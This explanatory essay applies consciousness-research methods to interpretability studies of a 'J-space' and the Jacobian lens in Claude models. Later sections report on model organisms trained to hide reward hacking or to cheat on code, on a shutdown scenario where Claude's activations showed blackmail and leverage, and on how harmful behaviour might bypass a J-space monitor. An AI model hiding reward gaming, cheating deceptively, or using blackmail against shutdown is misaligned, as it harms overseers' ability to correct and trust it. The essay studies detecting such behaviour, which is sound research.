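Anthropic borrowed both a theory and several experiments from consciousness research for its study of the J-space, the part of a model's activations tied to words the model is disposed to say. Many experiments in consciousness research work around two limits. Neuroscientists can record only a little of what a brain does, and they depend on what people tell them about their experience. Interpretability researchers hardly face the first limit, but the second is more serious for them because language models learned to talk about thoughts and feelings from text written by people.

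### Removing the report

In a no-report experiment, neuroscientists infer what someone sees from a sign such as eye movements. Interpretability researchers can read a model's activations directly and rule out any effect of the question they later ask. In a standard language model, the activations at one word can't depend on later words, so the activations during a passage are the same whatever question follows it.

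Training may still lead the model to represent information relevant to likely questions before anyone asks them. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user says they took Tylenol and their pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is standard, or 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose. Before the user had asked for anything, the Jacobian lens gave "safe" and "safely" for the smaller dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the larger one. In the base model, the version before Anthropic trained it to act as an assistant, the lens gave "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

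Block's bored monkey might think about the stripes even though nobody asked it to. Claude was in much the same position, because its training gave it a standing reason to assess the dose without being asked. The base model, which is nearly the same subject before it learned to respond to requests, can serve as a control that neuroscientists don't have.

The lens still depends on reports, because Gurnee and colleagues built it from the effects of activations on what the model says. A probe trained to distinguish the two doses would not depend on reports, because its labels come from the prompt. But the probe would show only that the activations encode which dose was given. To find out whether the model can access that information, a researcher has to connect the activations to something the model can say or do. The method therefore carries over in part. It removes the act of reporting more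 cleanly than any experiment on people, but claims about access still depend on reports or other behaviour.

### Same stimulus, different percept

Someone shown the same faint picture twice may see it once and miss it once, so consciousness researchers can compare seen with unseen trials. This method has no exact equivalent in language models, because a model given the same prompt twice produces the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Chance usually enters only afterwards, when software picks the next word from the model's scores.

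Ambiguous inputs are one substitute. When Gurnee and colleagues blended two countries into a single token, the middle layers settled on one country in some sentences and on the other in others. But the sentences themselves may have favoured one country or the other. A closer equivalent would keep the sentence fixed, add small random disturbances to the early layers, and sort the runs by the country the model settled on.

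Nanda has preliminary evidence that certain tokens, including Chinese characters for "what does this mean", become active when the open model Qwen processes ambiguous sentences, and that they affect how it processes them. This activity may mark a sentence as ambiguous, but researchers would need other evidence to tell which reading the model adopts.

Another substitute is to keep the text the same and change the instruction. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was in Python. They did the same with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each. The instruction typically raised the lens score for the imagined property's name by several standard deviations. The researchers also took a probe for each property and removed its J-space part. The instruction moved the readings of these probes by no more than about one standard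 deviation, while text that really had the property moved them by three to six.

The opposite also happened when a sentence that was actually in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations but left "past" far down the lens's ranking. Claude can apparently register a property of a text without being ready to name it, and can also be ready to name a property the text lacks. This is good evidence that the probes and the lens measure different things, though removing the J-space part from the probes made some difference likely.

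This method also carries over in part. Researchers can match the stimulus exactly, but they have to produce the variation themselves.

### Opposed instructions

In 1991 the psychologist Larry Jacoby described a way to separate deliberate from automatic uses of memory. Participants first encounter a word. Later they have to complete a fragment with that word, or with any word except that one. If the word comes to mind only automatically, they will tend to give it even when they are supposed to avoid it. Let *C* be the probability that a person can control their use of the word, and *A* the probability that it comes out automatically when they can't. Then:

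naming = *C* + *A*(1 − *C*)

failure to avoid = *A*(1 − *C*)

Gurnee and colleagues adapted this test for Claude. In one item, a sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. Claude was asked either to name the country or to name a different one. The researchers kept the 63 items on which Claude gave the implied answer with at least 85 per cent probability when asked for it, and at most 15 per cent when asked for a different one.

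When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-lens vector for "France" in the early workspace layers (38 to 54), Claude could still name the country, but it failed to avoid naming it about five times as often. Ablating another country's vector, which changed the activations by an equal amount, had a significantly smaller effect. They conclude that Claude uses the early representation to hold back the word.

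If conscious control helps with both tasks, as Jacoby's equations assume, it may seem odd that naming didn't suffer. It depends on how strong the automatic tendency is. Suppose that failures to avoid the concept rise from 5 to 25 per cent because *C* falls while *A* stays the same:

| Automatic tendency *A* | Naming before ablation | Naming after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| 0.50 | 95% | 75% |

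When the sentence strongly prompts "France", losing control hardly affects naming. Repeating the test with vaguer hints would help to distinguish two explanations. Naming should suffer too if the ablation removes control in general, but not if the early representation serves only to hold back words.

Ablating the same vector in late layers (75 to 92) made Claude less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Early removal therefore impaired only avoiding the word and late removal only naming it, which has the form of a double dissociation. But the late result is almost guaranteed. The vector is defined as a direction that makes Claude say "France", so removing it just before the output should make "France" less likely whatever the task. The early result is more informative, because removing a direction that favours the word made Claude say it more often.

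A second adaptation comes from trace conditioning. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people can learn to blink at the tone without being aware of the connection, but if a second or two passes between tone and puff, they learn only if they are aware of it. The model version uses sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that a sequence starting with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of distracting words in between. Dehaene and Naccache report, without giving figures, that ablating the J-space in preliminary tests impaired the prediction across longer gaps but not when the words were adjacent.

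This parallel is looser because a person has to keep the tone in mind until the puff arrives, whereas a transformer can attend directly to "violin" however many words have passed. Longer gaps may also be harder, in which case any damage to the model would hurt performance there first. Researchers could check this by making the adjacent case equally hard and by removing equally influential directions outside the J-space.

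Dehaene and Naccache also propose a test in which a pattern such as AAAAB repeats, so the final B is surprising locally but predictable overall. People need to be conscious to learn the overall pattern. A language model might learn it by copying earlier sequences, which could be automatic. Opposed instructions carry over well because they predict a specific error that general damage doesn't easily explain. The delay and pattern tests carry over only if the model has to solve them in a way similar to how people do.

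### Predictions registered by rivals

In Cogitate, proponents of rival theories agreed on their predictions before collecting the data. Some interpretability researchers have also registered predictions. For example, the team that certified circuits in seven chat models specified in advance how many interventions each claim would take, but no rival team helped choose the claims.

The exchange over the J-space came closer to an adversarial collaboration. Dehaene and Naccache discussed a draft with the Anthropic team in May and June 2026 and asked for further tests, some of which the team ran before publication. But the two were already sympathetic to the workspace interpretation, so they were not adversaries.

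One of the added experiments shows how an agreement between adversaries could have helped. Claude copied a sentence while holding in mind either two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or a concept and a calculation. The researchers took the tokens where the lens's top ten words included content from one task and checked how often they also included content from the other.

| Tasks held in mind | Both present | Expected without competition |
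|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 46% | 53% |
| A concept and a calculation | 9% | 29% |

The competition between concept and calculation looks like the unified stream that Butlin and colleagues describe, but the two concepts barely affect each other, which looks like a mere set of influential representations. Defenders and sceptics of the stream can each explain both results after the fact. Defenders can say that two simple concepts fit within the stream's capacity, and sceptics can say that arithmetic needs some tokens to itself for reasons unrelated to a unified stream. If both sides had committed to predictions first, at least one might have had to revise its view.

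This method carries over, and it should be much faster than in neuroscience. Cogitate took seven years. Rivals could run a test like this on a public model and repeat it whenever they disagreed about the analysis. To run it on Claude, outsiders would need Anthropic's cooperation. Otherwise they have to use another model, as Nanda did with Qwen, and may then disagree about whether the result applies to Claude.

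### Does the choice of method predict the conclusion?

Yaron and colleagues compiled a database of 412 experiments and found that a study's design often predicted which theory it would support. A similar database for interpretability would record each study's model, method, metric and conclusion, and might well show a similar pattern. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda in which the results of activation patching varied with how the researchers corrupted the input and measured the effect.

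A database of published studies can also be built for AI interpretability, but an experiment would usually be more informative. Yaron's team could only observe the designs that scientists had chosen, and those scientists also differed in the questions they asked, so a correlation across their studies can't show that the method caused the differences in their conclusions. With an open model, researchers can apply many methods to one behaviour in the same network. If the conclusions differed, this would show that the choice of method was responsible.

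### Checking a method against a known answer

Jonas and Kording tested neuroscientists' methods on a computer chip because they needed a system whose workings they already knew. Interpretability researchers can build such systems themselves. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists "model organisms", models deliberately given a known property, among the ways to check an explanation.

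The most complete way to check an interpretability method is to test it on a network whose mechanism was written by hand. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the researcher knows every step and can see whether the method recovers it. But trained networks may use mechanisms that nobody would think of writing, so a method that succeeds on compiled programs could still fail on them. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, the kind we use for hours on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, which breaks signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

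Models trained to have a hidden aim are more realistic. Other researchers had trained a model to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to this model. At the start of its responses, "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's top 25 words on all three types of prompt, including unrelated ones such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a model without the hidden aim, or when they applied the older logit lens to the model that had it.

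Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model trained in stages to cheat on coding tasks. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, the lens showed words like "fake", "fraud" and "secretly" as the model began to respond, but almost never showed them for a baseline model. The researchers describe this as a representation of deceptive intent. But much of the signal was already there after the first stage, when the model had trained on invented documents about cheating and had not yet practised it. The lens may therefore have detected an association between coding and cheating that the model learned from the documents. A good control would be a model trained on the same documents and then rewarded only for honest code.

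These tests were also easier than a real audit, because the researchers knew which words to look for. They knew what behaviour the training had encouraged, but not how the network produced it. Planting an aim in this way can therefore show whether a method detects that something is wrong, but not whether it explains the problem correctly. Testing the explanation would require planting a known mechanism.

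### Do models' reports track their internal states?

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added two numbers. Some components estimated the size of the sum while others worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the standard school method. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the fictitious explanations people sometimes give of their own behaviour.

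The model probably gave the explanation taught in school because that explanation is common in its training text. It could also learn to describe feelings from that text, whether or not it had any. Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes.

Lindsey did this later in 2025 by adding concepts to Claude's activations and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never claimed to notice one when he had injected nothing, and the injections didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions. A detection counted only if Claude reported the injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words.

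Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald reached a more negative conclusion that year with a different control. They asked models whether sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model can access its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. The researchers found no evidence of a better match.

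Lindsey tested whether an unusual state can cause a report, while Song and colleagues tested whether ordinary answers about language draw on the model's own state. These results are compatible because a model could sometimes detect an injected concept and still answer most questions about itself from general knowledge. Comparing the model with a similar one is especially useful because it would also help identify reports that are accurate but not introspective.

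The J-space study adds a case in which the model's text didn't match its activations. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to choose between outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its answer for it with the option it had rejected. "BUT" became much more prominent in the lens than it did in the base model or in controls where they supplied Claude's preferred option or a factual error. Yet Claude went on to argue for the rejected option in 88 per cent of cases. When they supplied a factual error, or a preference that plainly didn't suit the person described, it argued for the mistake only 3 per cent of the time.

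In another test, which seems to reveal self-monitoring, Claude had to copy a sentence without thinking about a particular concept, but the concept usually appeared in the J-space anyway. Words beginning with "fail" reached the lens's top five in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" did in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model. Neither appeared when Claude was told to think about the concept. However, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction not to think of something may itself evoke the idea of failure. Comparing failed with successful attempts would help distinguish these explanations, although success was rare with these prompts.

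The evidence from Claude's descriptions of experience is similarly ambiguous. The ablation that made them mechanical only slightly reduced the quality of Claude's stories, so it didn't just impair Claude's writing in general. But it also made descriptions of other people's experience mechanical, so the states it removed may contain what Claude has learned about how people write about feelings.

### Two frameworks and one claim

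Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that interpretability researchers often stop too early, once they have located a component that affects a behaviour. For example, researchers had located components that carry facts in a GPT model, but changing those components didn't reliably edit the facts. Similarly, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits are involved in speech, but they understood the circuits' functions better only after proposing the computational steps that speech requires.

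Vilas and colleagues therefore want explanations to connect Marr's three levels: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the machinery that carries out the procedure. A proposed procedure suggests what to look for in the machinery, and the machinery limits which procedures are plausible. They doubt that researchers can avoid theory by cataloguing the smallest parts first, because even deciding what to record and disturb requires assumptions. Efforts to map every connection in the brain faced this problem, and also the problem that circuits rarely correspond one-to-one with abilities.

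Hu and colleagues offer five principles and warn that every inference depends on how researchers measure. The table applies the principles to the claim that Claude uses the early J-space representation of a concept to avoid naming it.

| Principle | What it asks here | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Inference depends on measurement | Would another way of finding the concept's direction give the same result? | A control with other concepts, but no second method |
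| 1. Treat the object of explanation as a hypothesis | Is one word's direction the right unit? | Assumed |
| 2. Distinguish information that is present from information that is used | Does removing it affect avoidance? | Yes, failures rise about fivefold |
| 3. Distinguish causal relevance from causal role | Does it specify what to avoid? | Suggested by the intact naming |
| 4. Distinguish roles from their organisation | What reads it, and how does that hold back the word? | Not traced |
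| 5. Look for what stays the same across conditions | Does the result hold for other kinds of prompt and other models? | 63 items of one kind |

The evidence is strongest on the second principle. Gurnee and colleagues could strengthen the evidence on the third by replacing "France" with "Spain" in the early layers instead of deleting it, an experiment they have already used elsewhere. If later layers use the representation to determine what to avoid, Claude should avoid Spain and say "France" more freely. If losing the representation only makes a difficult task harder, Claude should make more mistakes without avoiding Spain in particular.

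The fourth principle raises a puzzle because Claude could still name France after the ablation, so the concept must have reached the late layers by another route. Perhaps the layers after the ablation rebuilt it from the croissants and the Louvre, much as Ouro's later loops rebuilt a deleted concept. If so, we still need to explain why Claude couldn't use the rebuilt concept to avoid the word, and one possibility is that it arrived too late.

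Vilas and colleagues' levels lead to a similar assessment. The task is clear, and a plausible procedure is to identify the implied country, exclude it and choose another. The experiment locates only the information needed for the second step. Their framework is more useful for designing the swap, because the procedure has to be specified first, while Hu and colleagues' principles are better for finding where a claim goes beyond the result. Neither framework sets a standard for how strong the evidence must be at each step.

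### Monitoring without a settled mechanism

Someone who wants to catch a model misbehaving may not need such a complete explanation. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that neural networks may not have a single correct decomposition, just as biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which is the correct division of life. For example, sparse autoencoders divide a concept more or less finely depending on the experimenter's settings. This is a failure only if there is a unique set of features to find. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

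Some leading teams have moved in this direction. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that his team has turned to safety problems in current models and uses tasks that can test its progress. He expects the Jacobian lens to help in audits mainly by suggesting hypotheses, and to produce many false positives.

Anthropic writes that its interpretability team increasingly applies its methods to real models, and that techniques for describing a model's inner workings in plain language make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues say the Jacobian lens needs little enough compute to flag transcripts for review at scale, but they don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to monitor a model.

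One of Anthropic's plain-language techniques trains Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. This brings back part of the problem with reports, because the translator is also a language model and may produce text that is plausible but wrong. Gurnee and colleagues tried to limit this risk with what they call an oracle lens. One model proposes short phrases, and a second model, trained beforehand and then frozen, converts them back into directions in the activations. They reward the first model only if those directions reconstruct the original activation well.

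The researchers tried the oracle lens on the emails in which an executive planned to shut Claude down. The ordinary Jacobian lens could show blackmail only as the fragment "black", while the oracle lens produced phrases about exposing the affair and having personal leverage. By the researchers' measure, its phrases explained an average of 31 per cent of the variation in activations. Because they leave most of it unexplained, the oracle lens is a promising way to find things worth investigating but a poor basis for concluding that nothing is wrong.

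A monitor's users need to know what it misses. Suppose a monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful plans that pass through the J-space and none of those that don't. If *s* is the share that pass through it, then:

share of harmful plans caught = 0.95 × *s*

In a test model where every harmful plan passes through the J-space, the monitor would catch 95 per cent of them. If only 60 per cent did so in the deployed model, it would catch 57 per cent. Gurnee and colleagues warn that, with enough reinforcement, a harmful behaviour could become automatic and bypass the J-space, as Claude's line-breaking does. A developer can run the monitor without knowing *s*, the share of harmful plans that pass through the J-space. But to estimate *s*, researchers have to find out how the harmful behaviour works or catch enough of it by some other means.
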